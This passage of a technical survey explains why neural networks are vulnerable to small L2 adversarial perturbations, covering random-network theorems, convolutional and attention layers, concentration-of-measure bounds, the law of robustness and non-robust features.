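Montanari and Wu argue that the constant-output example is special because its network gives every input the same sign. If each sign occurs on a substantial share of inputs, most inputs have one of the opposite sign nearby, whatever the network's depth, at least when inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. A single gradient step may still fail to reach it, because deeper networks compute rougher functions. A network with odd activations satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so it can't have the same sign everywhere, which helps explain why Daniely could prove a theorem for such networks with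 no limit on depth. His theorem for ReLU assumes constant depth, as does the more recent one by Daniely and Mehalel.

### Biases make the weight scale matter

Once a ReLU network has biases, the scale of its weights affects the decision boundary, and the effect grows with depth. Suppose the weights have variance 1/(fan-in) and the biases have variance 1. ReLU halves the mean square of the signal at each layer, and the next biases bring it back up. But the biases are the same for every input, so they restore the size of the signal but not the differences between inputs.

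After ten hidden layers, the gradient is 32 times shorter, but the output is the same size. For an input of length 28, the median linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is about 30, compared with 0.67 without biases. The nearest point where the output changes sign, if there is one, may be farther away than the length of the input. *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows almost constant outputs for such a network with ten layers of 100 neurons and two-dimensional inputs.

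Smaller biases have the same effect more slowly. If biases supply 10% of the variance at every layer, the formula of Di Lillo and colleagues implies that the expected boundary shrinks by about 5% per layer, leaving 0.5% after a hundred layers.

Changing the depth or the variances of the weights and biases can't bring the boundary much closer to a typical input, because De Palma and colleagues' lower bound on the distance for infinitely wide networks doesn't depend on any of them.

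### Skip connections and normalisation

*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) points out that practical ReLU networks rely on skip connections and normalisation layers. Both change how quickly inputs become alike.

*Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang, 2017) showed that skip connections slow this process. In ordinary networks with activations such as tanh, differences between inputs typically shrink or grow exponentially with depth, whereas with skip connections the change is often polynomial. The alignment in wide bias-free ReLU networks is already polynomial, so skip connections there only slow it. If a layer adds new values with the same variance as the signal it copies, half of the result is a copy, and small angles shrink half as fast.

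Layers that add less to the signal they copy preserve even more of the angle between inputs. If each of ℓ layers adds new values with only 1/ℓ of the variance of the signal it copies, perpendicular inputs end up about 75° apart in the infinite-width limit, however large ℓ is. All the layers together align the inputs about as much as one ordinary layer does, so depth alone no longer makes the network constant.

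The effect of normalisation depends on the type. One type rescales each layer's vector to a fixed length by multiplying it by a positive number. In a ReLU network without biases or skip connections, this never changes the sign of the output, so the decision boundary does not move.

Other types of normalisation also subtract an average. If a layer subtracts the mean of its neurons' values after ReLU, it removes the positive part that all inputs share, and nearby inputs move apart instead of together. Di Lillo and colleagues' formula then has the expected boundary growing by a factor of √(π/(π − 1)), about 1.21, per layer, so ten hidden layers make it 6.8 times as large. For d = 784, the median linear estimate of the distance to the boundary falls from 2.4% of the input's length to about 0.35%, so this kind of normalisation makes a deep random network more vulnerable. The random-network theorems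 above don't cover batch normalisation, which averages each neuron's values over a batch of inputs and so makes the output for one input depend on the others.

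## Do convolutional networks behave the same way?

A convolutional layer uses the same small set of weights at every position in an image, whereas the theorems so far apply to networks in which each neuron has its own random weights. Consider a 32×32 colour image, which has 1,024 positions and three values at each, one per colour channel. A neuron in a 3×3 convolutional layer receives the 27 values in a 3×3 patch. If the layer has 64 output channels, it has 64 neurons with different weights at each position, and every position uses the same 64 sets of weights. The layer's 65,536 neurons therefore share 1,728 weights, while a fully connected layer with as many neurons would have about 201 million.

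Convolutional networks pose two problems for the earlier proofs. First, those proofs count the neurons that switch and rely on random signs cancelling, so they need neurons that behave independently. Neurons in the same channel share weights, so in a uniformly grey image, where every patch is the same (ignoring the edges), they all have the same value and switch together. Second, the proofs use the fact that rotating the whole input space doesn't change the distribution of a random network. This isn't true of convolutional networks, because each neuron depends only on neighbouring pixels.

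### Rotating the channels

Daniely uses a smaller symmetry that convolutional networks do have. The input is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where n is the number of positions and each xᵢ is a vector of d channel values. In this section, d counts only the input's channels, so the input has nd coordinates. Applying the same rotation to the channel vector at every position has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights. If those weights have no preferred direction, as with Gaussian weights, the rotated weights are as probable as the originals, so the distribution of the random network doesn't change.

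As in the fully connected case, drawing a random network is therefore the same as drawing a network g and rotating its input at random. The rotation moves x to a random point in its orbit, the set of all inputs that can be reached by rotating x. If g has a sign flip near almost every point in the orbit, the random network is likely to have one near x.

An isoperimetric inequality, which limits how many points can lie far from a given set, shows that this is the case. SO(d) is the group of rotations in d dimensions. If a set contains a share p of these rotations, the share that is further than ε from the set is at most

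e^(−(d−2)ε²p²/8).

When d is large, almost every rotation is close to any set that isn't too small. So if g is positive on a substantial share of the orbit and negative on another, almost every point in the orbit is close to both a positive and a negative point. (The inequality applies here to random weights; other papers apply similar ones to the distribution of the inputs.)

The proof needs only the rotation symmetry and the fact that both signs are common. It doesn't use gradients, so it doesn't show how to find the perturbation.

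### How far away is the sign flip?

With odd activations, both signs are equally common, because reversing every channel value reverses the output. This reversal is a rotation only when d is even, so Daniely assumes an even number of channels. The fully connected bound given earlier, τ‖x‖/√(d − 2), is a special case of his Theorem 3.1. When the first layer is convolutional, with the same probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), the output is either zero at x or changes sign within a distance of

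τ‖x‖ₛₚ/√(d − 2).

Here ‖x‖ₛₚ is the spectral norm of the matrix whose columns are the channel vectors x₁, …, xₙ, meaning the greatest length that a vector of length 1 can have after the matrix is applied to it. This norm appears because a rotation at distance ε from the identity moves x by at most ε‖x‖ₛₚ.

The spectral norm reaches its maximum, ‖x‖, when all the channel vectors are parallel, as in a grey image, where the three colour values are equal at every pixel. It reaches its minimum, ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the smaller of d and n, when the channel vectors are spread evenly over as many directions as possible. For an input with 1,024 positions and 64 channels, ignoring the factor τ, the relative distance is about 13% if the vectors are parallel and 1.6% if they are evenly spread. A fully connected network with the same 65,536 inputs would have a relative distance of about 0.39%,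 again up to a constant.

The 13% isn't just the result of a loose proof. Suppose a network multiplies the channel vector at each position by the same random vector w and averages the results:

f(x) = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n.

If every xᵢ in the image equals the same vector c, the smallest perturbation that flips the sign changes every position equally. Its length relative to the image is the absolute cosine of the angle between w and c, which is typically about 1/√d for d channels, regardless of the number of positions. With three channels, half of these networks need a perturbation at least half as long as the image. For a fully connected random linear function on a 224×224 colour image, the median was 0.17% of the image's length.

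Adding ReLU layers doesn't remove the symmetry behind this example. If the network processes every position the same way and averages over them at the end, its gradient at a uniform image is the same at every position. A gradient step can then only shift the colour of every pixel by the same amount. Photographs aren't uniform, so the effect on them is probably weaker.

### Why both signs are common with ReLU

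A random ReLU network can output the same sign on almost every input, as very deep networks do, so Daniely has to rule this out. His Theorem 3.2 assumes constant depth, Gaussian weights, and channel vectors that all have the same length. The number of channels in the input and in each hidden layer must grow faster than log(nd). The formula for the distance is unchanged, but τ must now exceed log d for the guarantee to be useful, so the distance gains a logarithmic factor.

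The proof uses m random points from the orbit of x, where m is about √(log d). At every position, the channel vectors of any two of these points are very likely to be at least 60° apart. Each hidden layer brings the points closer together, but with a fixed number of layers they stay some minimum distance apart. The network's outputs at these points are then m Gaussians that aren't too strongly correlated.

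Sudakov's inequality implies that the expected largest output grows at least as fast as √(log m), while its variance stays bounded. As m grows, the largest output is therefore almost certainly positive and, by symmetry, the smallest is almost certainly negative. If one sign covered less than 1/m² of the orbit, m random points from the orbit would rarely include one with that sign. Both signs must therefore cover at least about 1/log d of the orbit in most networks.

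The argument needs enormous values of d. Even to compare ten points, the input would need about 3 × 10⁴³ channels.

### One gradient step is enough

Daniely and Mehalel prove a stronger result that also provides an attack. In their networks, the image's edges wrap around, every convolutional layer keeps all n positions, and the final layer has a separate weight for each channel at each position. For any input chosen in advance with coordinates between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant length flips the output's sign with probability at least 95%.

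If most coordinates are not close to zero, the input's length is about √(nd), so the relative perturbation size is of order 1/√(nd). Daniely and Schacham proved the same scale for fully connected networks, taking the dimension to be the total number of coordinates, here nd. This result is consistent with the averaging example because that network has no separate final weights for different positions.

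The proof shows that the three conditions described earlier hold: the output isn't too large, the gradient isn't too small, and the gradient hardly changes nearby.

To bound the output, Daniely and Mehalel bound the mean square of the neurons' values layer by layer. This step still works when weights are shared, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other.

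The bound on the gradient's length relies on different channels at the same position having independent weights. With q channels, the probability that a layer shortens a given vector too much at one position is at most e^(−0.005q). The proof has to rule this out at all n positions at once, so q must be at least a constant multiple of log n.

Smoothness matters for the third condition. If the activation is smooth and the convolutions don't stretch vectors too much, a step of constant length changes the slopes of a layer's neurons by a vector of constant length. Backpropagation multiplies each slope by one entry of a vector from the layers above. In a layer with N neurons, these entries are only about 1/√N, because the final layer spreads its weight over all the positions. The gradient therefore changes by only about 1/√N, ignoring constants and logarithms.

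This reasoning fails for ReLU, whose slope jumps between 0 and 1. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would still work, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose a layer has a million neurons whose values follow a standard normal distribution. Moving the vector of values by a distance of 1 can switch at most about 12,000 neurons, because neurons farther from zero need larger changes to switch. If the entries of the backpropagated vector are about 1/1,000, these switches change it by about √12,000/1,000, or 0.11. A full proof would also have to handle shared weights, which can put many neurons close to zero at the same time.

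### Splitting a convolution into frequencies

The remaining step is to bound the largest singular value of a random convolution, which is the most it can stretch any vector. For a 224×224 image with 64 channels, the convolution acts on 3.2 million dimensions. The proofs for fully connected layers check a grid of directions, which here would require a number of grid points exponential in 3.2 million. The probability of failure at each point would have to be small enough to offset that number. But for some directions, such as inputs that are the same at every position, it is exponentially small only in the number of channels.

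Daniely and Mehalel avoid this problem with a Fourier decomposition, which writes the input as a sum of waves. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so it turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency and therefore acts on each frequency separately. With d channels, each frequency has at most 2d dimensions (one cosine and one sine amplitude per channel), or 128 in the example.

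The grid argument works in so few dimensions. The probability of failure at each frequency is exponentially small in d, and there are at most n frequencies, so it is again enough for the number of channels to exceed a constant multiple of log n. With probability at least 99%, the convolution stretches no vector by more than a factor of 30. If it also has far fewer output channels than input channels, it shortens no vector passed back through it by more than a factor of 20.

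The second bound isn't needed for the sign-flip theorem. But if the activation's slope never falls below some positive constant, the bound gives a simpler proof in the style of Daniely and Schacham, because the gradient then stays large everywhere.

### Do the assumptions fit real networks?

The table gives the order of the relative distance, without constants. Here n is the number of positions and d is the number of input channels.

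| Activation | Depth | Channels | Relative distance | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | any | even number in the input | ‖x‖ₛₚ/(‖x‖√d) | none given |
| ReLU | constant | more than log(nd) in the input and every hidden layer | log d times the above | none given |
| Smooth | constant | at least a multiple of log n, and no large increase between layers | 1/√(nd) | one gradient step |

None of these theorems is useful for an ordinary three-channel image. The theorem for odd activations excludes odd values of d, and even if we ignore this and set d = 3, a 95% guarantee requires a distance of at least 6.3‖x‖. Moving the input to the origin, a distance of only ‖x‖, already brings the output to zero. To guarantee that a distance of 0.1‖x‖ is enough, the input would need about 11,800 channels if the channel vectors are parallel, or about 110 if they are spread evenly over very many positions.

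The bound improves if the first layer cuts the image into patches that don't overlap, because each patch then counts as one position and its pixel values as channels. With 16×16 patches, a 224×224 colour image has 196 positions with 768 channels each. For odd activations, the 95% guarantee is then at most 39% of the input's length, and 2.8% if the patches are perpendicular and equally long. Patches of a photograph usually have brightness in common, so the guarantee is closer to 39%.

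Daniely and Mehalel formally assume that each layer has far fewer channels than the one before, with a published constant of 20,000. Only the lower bound on the singular values needs such a large reduction. They point out that the upper bound, which is enough for the sign-flip theorem, still holds if the number of channels doubles from layer to layer. The lower limit on the number of channels is harder to meet. For a 224×224 image and three convolutional layers, one of the failure probabilities falls below 1% only when every layer, including the input, has about 3,400 channels.

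The guaranteed step is also very long. With one convolutional layer and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the bound is about 29,500 units. An input would need about 87 billion coordinates for that bound to be a tenth of the input's L2 norm.

Experiments suggest that most of these conditions are needed only for the proofs. De Palma and colleagues measured the 1/√(nd) scaling in ReLU networks on three-channel images, and the first layer of some of these networks increased the number of channels from 3 to 128. The images had independent random pixel values between 0 and 1, which makes ‖x‖ₛₚ about 91% of ‖x‖, close to the least favourable case for Daniely's bound.

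But the final layer of their residual network had separate weights for different positions, as in Daniely and Mehalel's theorem. The network had no global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions just before the output, so the experiments don't show whether the same scaling holds for random networks that have it.

### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, use attention layers, which turn each vector in a sequence into a weighted average of all of them. These vectors are called tokens. If the n rows of X are tokens with d coordinates each, a simplified attention layer computes

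softmax(XWXᵀ/√d) X.

The matrix XWXᵀ/√d contains a score for every pair of tokens, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

In *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) studied how much this layer's output can change, relative to its norm, when one token moves by at most √d. They took W to be Gaussian and the tokens to have norm √d. In a fully connected random layer, the relative change is of order 1/√n, so a single token hardly matters in a long text. In the attention layer, it stays above a positive constant as the text gets longer, provided n grows no faster than d/log⁴ d. They prove this by finding a change to one token that attracts almost all the attention of a constant fraction of the others. In simulations, replacing softmax with ReLU made the sensitivity fall as the text got longer.

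This property differs from having a sign flip nearby. A fully connected network's output can change sign even though its hidden layer hardly changes, because the output is small compared with the lengths of the vectors that produce it. An attention layer's output could change a lot in length without changing any sign. The perturbations are also longer. Changing one of 512 tokens by its full length is a relative perturbation of 4.4%, while a perturbation of length ‖X‖/√(nd) is only 0.16% when d = 768, the token size of the language model BERT-Base.

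*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves, under a specific model of the data, that small enough perturbations hardly change the attention weights of adversarially trained vision transformers. This is compatible with the high sensitivity of random attention layers, where an attacker can make much larger changes by replacing a whole token.

Daniely's general theorem implies a sign flip for a simple random attention network. Reversing the sign of every token leaves the scores unchanged and reverses the weighted averages, so the layer is an odd function. If W and a final linear layer have independent Gaussian weights, applying the same rotation to every token doesn't change the network's distribution. The bound τ‖X‖ₛₚ/√(d − 2) therefore applies, where d is the token size. For d = 768 and 512 tokens, the 95% guarantee lies between 1.7% and 39% of ‖X‖,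 depending on how evenly the tokens are spread.

Full transformers also contain layers with activations such as ReLU, which aren't odd functions, so a proof for them would have to show separately that both signs are common. In language models, the perturbed tokens may not correspond to actual words.

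## Is the network or the data distribution responsible?

In the theorems so far, vulnerability comes from the network, and the results hold for any distribution of inputs. Other work proves that some input distributions make every classifier vulnerable, whatever its architecture or training. These proofs rely on isoperimetry, a geometric property that is much stronger in high dimensions.

### How a small region can be close to almost everything

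An isoperimetric inequality implies that, among all regions covering 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1, a round cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. On an ordinary globe, such a cap is far from most points and would have to expand by 2.7 times the sphere's radius to cover 99% of the surface.

In high dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere only has to expand slightly to cover nearly all of it. The squared coordinates of a point on the sphere add up to 1, so each of the d coordinates is typically about 1/√d in size. Nearly all of the surface is therefore close to the equator, whichever point we call the north pole. For d = 784, the 1% cap around the north pole ends 0.083 above the equator, and the 1% cap around the south pole begins 0.083 below it. Expanding the northern cap by 0.166 covers everything except the southern cap.

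| Share of the sphere in the region | Distance that reaches 99% of points, d = 784 | Same, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3% of the radius | 0.60% |
| 1% | 17% | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 22% | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 25% | 1.8% |

The distance is again of order ‖x‖/√d because, as with a random linear function, two independent directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The randomness here comes from the inputs, whereas in the random-network theorems, including the one that Daniely proved with an isoperimetric inequality, it comes from the weights.

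### Classifiers that make a few errors

If the small region is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, almost every input is close to an error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this on an artificial task in which the classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. They proved that if it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in d dimensions, the mean distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about z/√d, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. With 500 dimensions and 1% errors, this bound is 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate about 6,000 times lower.

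They then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that moved points only along the sphere, which kept their correct labels unchanged, still found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. If the network's true error rate were one in 10 million, the theorem would limit this mean distance to at most about 0.23. In a larger experiment with 60 networks of three architectures, the measured distance was always close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate. This suggests that the networks' errors were spread about as favourably for robustness as the geometry permits.

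But the geometry doesn't explain why there were any errors. Measuring the length of the input solves the task perfectly, and a network with the activation t² learned a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the same network to a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but its decision boundary crossed the spheres in places. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that classifies the two spheres robustly from a modest number of examples. Whether errors exist on this task therefore depends on the model and its training, although the data distribution determines how close the nearest error is.

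Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to many other distributions. They define α(b) as the largest share of inputs that can be further than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. A distribution has *concentration of measure* if α(b) falls quickly as b grows. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the errors would all be further than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs, so they could make up a share of at most α(b). Applying the definition again to the inputs within b of an error shows that all but a share of at most α(b₂) of inputs lie within b + b₂ of an error.

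For uniform distributions on spheres, Gaussian distributions and many others, α falls fast enough that steps of relative size about 1/√d are enough. The theorem covers any classifier with a constant error rate, however small, but not one that makes no errors.

### Classifiers that make no errors

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed that exception by looking at the classifier's regions instead of its errors. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the sphere, the other labels cover at least half, so nearly every point lies close to one of them. The remaining condition is about density. Let V be the highest density of the class compared with a uniform distribution. Then a random member of the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within a distance ε along the sphere, with probability at least

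1 − V √(π/8) e^(−(d−1)ε²/2).

For d = 784 and ε = 0.17, this lower bound is above 99% even for a class whose density reaches 1,000 times that of the uniform distribution. The bound weakens quickly for shorter steps or denser classes, and at ε = 0.1 it guarantees nothing once V reaches 80.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected its exponent. With the correction, the probability that a step of length ε can change an image's prediction is at least 1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class. If all pixel values are independent and uniform, U is 1 and a step of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of images, at any resolution. For a 28×28 image, that step is about 6% of the image's length.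 Pixels in real photographs are far from independent and uniform, so the strength of the bound for photographs depends on how large U is for them.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used a more realistic description of images. They assume that a generator, such as a neural network that produces pictures, turns a vector of k independent standard Gaussian numbers into an image. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L and no class covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier at least

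1 − √(π/2) e^(−η²/(2L²))

of the images have a perturbation of length at most η that changes the prediction. For η = 2L this is 83%. If we scale the images to have an average length of about √k, the relative size is about 2L/√k. The number that matters is k, the dimension of the generator's input, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with k = 100 and compared the bound with the distances at which attacks changed the predictions on generated images. The table gives the relative distance within which the prediction changes for a quarter of the images.

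| Data set | Bound for any classifier | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 36% | 0.39% to 1.4% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.020% to 0.023% | 0.20% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were more than 400 times as vulnerable as the bound requires. The bound may be loose, because Fawzi and colleagues had to estimate the generator's smoothness cautiously. But adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, made the distance ten times larger on the same data, so networks don't have to be that fragile on this data. The random-network theory doesn't predict the measured distance either. For a random linear function with 3,072 inputs, the corresponding distance is 0.58%, about 25 times that of the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

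### Fitting noisy labels smoothly

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, combine conditions on the data with the size of the network. Their theorem is about any family of functions with p adjustable parameters, fitted to n examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1. It makes three main assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Here this means that any function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.
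- The labels contain noise, so that even someone who knew the true distribution would predict them with a mean squared error of σ² > 0.
- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

With high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is at least ε below σ² then has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

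(ε/σ)√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Such a function has fitted some of the noise. If there are as many parameters as examples, the square root is √d, or 28 for a 28×28 image. To bring it down to 1, the network needs d parameters for every example, which is 47 million for the 60,000 training images of MNIST.

The proof is short in the simplest case, where the labels are random signs and the function fits them exactly. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L is usually close to its mean, so it takes at least one of the values 1 and −1 with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). Roughly half of the examples have that value as their label, so the function fits all n examples with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A family with p parameters behaves like about e^p functions, so probably none of them fits the labels unless p is at least about nd/L².

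This argument requires noise, because without it the true labelling could be a smooth function that a small network might represent. Like any lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the law doesn't guarantee a sign flip near a typical input.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on adversarially trained MNIST networks and called the comparison highly speculative. Assuming that MNIST images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions, they estimated that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to about three million. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as robustly trained networks had at the time.

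Bubeck and Sellke showed that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law of robustness. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks with unlimited weights still obey it up to a logarithmic factor, for data drawn uniformly from a sphere or from a Gaussian.

The assumption about the inputs matters more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a version for any bounded data, but the bound loses the factor √d and so is weak for networks with more parameters than examples. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. For such data, the original bound still holds if the number of parameters is at most a moderate multiple of the number of examples. Beyond that it weakens, and a constant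 slope requires only about n√d parameters instead of nd. For MNIST-sized images, this is 28 parameters per example instead of 784.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which one type of model, whose first layer is random and never trained, stayed fragile however many parameters it had.

### If people aren't fooled, a robust classifier exists

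People usually still recognise a photograph correctly after a perturbation that fools a network. If human vision is robust to small L2 perturbations, no theorem that guarantees similarly small adversarial perturbations for every classifier can apply to photographs. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and conclude that a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input can't describe such images. The robustness of human vision is plausible but hard to test. Attackers can compute the gradient of a network but not of a person's visual system, so tests on people are weaker.

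Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its members in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with d. For example, suppose a classifier assigns a class to the inputs in a ball of radius 1. The inputs that are safe from perturbations of length 0.1 lie in a ball of radius 0.9, whose volume is 0.9^d times as large. For d = 784, that is about 10⁻³⁶ of the original volume. If the classifier is robust, nearly all members of the class must lie in this smaller ball.

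Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is easily confused with concentration of measure, where every large set is close to most inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localised" instead. If the classes occupy sets that are mostly more than 2ε apart, a classifier can resist most perturbations of length ε by giving each set and its surroundings the right label. Localisation alone doesn't guarantee this separation, since two classes could occupy the same tiny set.

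In one of their examples, two classes lie on a sphere. Points in the first class are at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 from a fixed point, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. A flat boundary around the first class is robust in any dimension, since a perturbation of length 0.01 changes the prediction for only 10% of the first class and almost none of the second. The bound by Shafahi and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because the density of the first class is unbounded near the fixed point. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends the reasoning to attacks that change only a few pixels.

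These results show that a robust classifier exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. They are therefore compatible with the random-network theorems, which allow rare exceptions.

### Measurements on real images

Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST images and lies at a mean distance of 6.59 from an image. For an ordinary convolutional network that misclassified 0.7% of images, the mean distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows a classifier to make slightly more errors and still keep them about five times as far away, on average.

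In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a method for estimating the concentration of measure of a real data set from samples. They found that concentration permits much more robustness than the best adversarially trained networks achieve, and concluded that it explains only a small part of the vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) introduced a more accurate method. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the new method's estimates strengthened that conclusion.

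In the most direct recent test, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied how localisation changes with resolution. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by generator, and shrank each picture to several sizes. For each class, they measured the volume of a box that contains all its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's sides was about 45% of the full range of pixel values at 32×32 pixels and about 5% at 96×96. A box with sides of 5% in 27,648 dimensions has an extremely small volume, so the classes are strongly localised, and more so at higher resolution.

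This makes the bound by Shafahi and colleagues useless for these pictures. The perturbations that fool networks typically have a mean squared error between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or roughly 0.3 to 2.6 levels per pixel on a scale of 255. The bound would be informative only for mean squared errors at least 2,000 times larger than the upper end of that range.

The volume estimates are rough because many classes had only a few hundred original images, and rotating, cropping and filtering brought each class to at least 30,000. Much of the localisation is also common to all the images in a data set. At 96×96, a box around all the seed photographs had an average side of about 10%, only twice that of a box around a single class. This probably reflects the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and it doesn't show that the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier.

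Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks, some with defences, at resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400 and attacked them. As the resolution rose, the attacks needed less error per pixel to fool the networks on 90% of images, even though the theorems about all classifiers no longer applied. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the architecture or some other interaction between geometry and data. Similarly, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*, the geometry of the sphere is probably not the whole explanation for real images.

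### Predictive patterns that people ignore

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues gave another explanation based on data, one that doesn't claim robust classifiers are impossible. They argued that images contain *non-robust features*, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using these patterns, even though people don't notice them.

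Those who hold the data distribution responsible mainly cite an experiment described in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Researchers perturb a picture of a dog until a trained network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". A new network trained entirely on such pictures learns to classify unaltered images. Every training label looks wrong or random to a person, so the new network must have learned from patterns that the perturbations added. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such patterns in medical data too.

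Critics dispute how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* points out that some adversarial examples may exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights rather than predictive features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that only some non-robust features drive adversarial predictions, and a 2023 finding that non-robust features are useful for supervised learning but not for other ways of training. It also identifies unaltered photographs that robust networks classify better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks there. Gorton and Lewis instead hold the network responsible, attributing adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

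Random networks are vulnerable even though they have learned nothing from data, so non-robust features aren't necessary for vulnerability. But the random-network theorems can't explain why perturbations of trained networks carry information about the labels.

### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Most of these results can be true together. The random-network theorems and the theorems about all classifiers both give upper bounds on the distance to a different prediction, so where the assumptions of both hold, the distance is at most the smaller bound. The disagreement is over which cause determines the distance in trained networks. Experiments can address this by changing the data, the network or the training one at a time.

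Shafahi and colleagues increased the dimension of MNIST images without changing their content by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the best possible relative robustness unchanged. Doubling the side length doubles both an image's L2 norm and the size of the perturbations the best classifier can tolerate. Under the random-network theorems, relative robustness should instead halve, because √d doubles. Ordinarily trained networks did become much more vulnerable on the enlarged images, which the data distribution can't explain. With adversarial training, however, the tolerated perturbations grew in proportion to the side length, as the best possible robustness does.

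Another experiment kept the dimension nearly the same and changed the images. MNIST enlarged to 56×56 has 3,136 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has 3,072. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Dimension alone can't explain that difference, so the complexity of the images must matter too, either because it lowers the limit on robustness for every classifier or because it makes a robust classifier harder to learn.

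Another test is whether adversarial examples transfer between networks. Trained networks often share them, whereas independently drawn random networks rarely do. Fawzi and colleagues prove that sharing is unavoidable under their assumptions. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of images, at least 73% of images each have a perturbation of length at most 2L that changes both predictions. Non-robust features would also produce transfer, because networks trained on similar data would learn the same ones. Transfer therefore suggests a cause that the networks acquired in training, though a shared architecture could contribute.

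Researchers could further separate the explanations by repeating the experiment with mislabelled pictures, using perturbations made for an untrained network. Those perturbations depend only on random weights, so a new network trained on them should do no better than chance on ordinary images. Repeating the experiment with perturbations made at intervals during the first network's training would show when they begin to carry information about the labels, and whether the distance to the decision boundary changes at the same time.

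## How is L2 vulnerability measured?

Comparing random and trained networks requires measuring the L2 distance from an input to the nearest point with a different prediction. For a linear function, a formula gives this distance directly. For a ReLU network, computing it exactly usually takes too long, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds. An attack searches for a point with a different prediction, and the distance to any such point it finds is an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below some length changes the prediction, so that length is a lower bound. A failed attack does not give a lower bound, because a better attack might have succeeded.

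### Minimal distance and robust accuracy

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the minimal distance at an image x as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. Dividing this distance by ‖x‖ and averaging over the test images gives a single relative perturbation size for each network.

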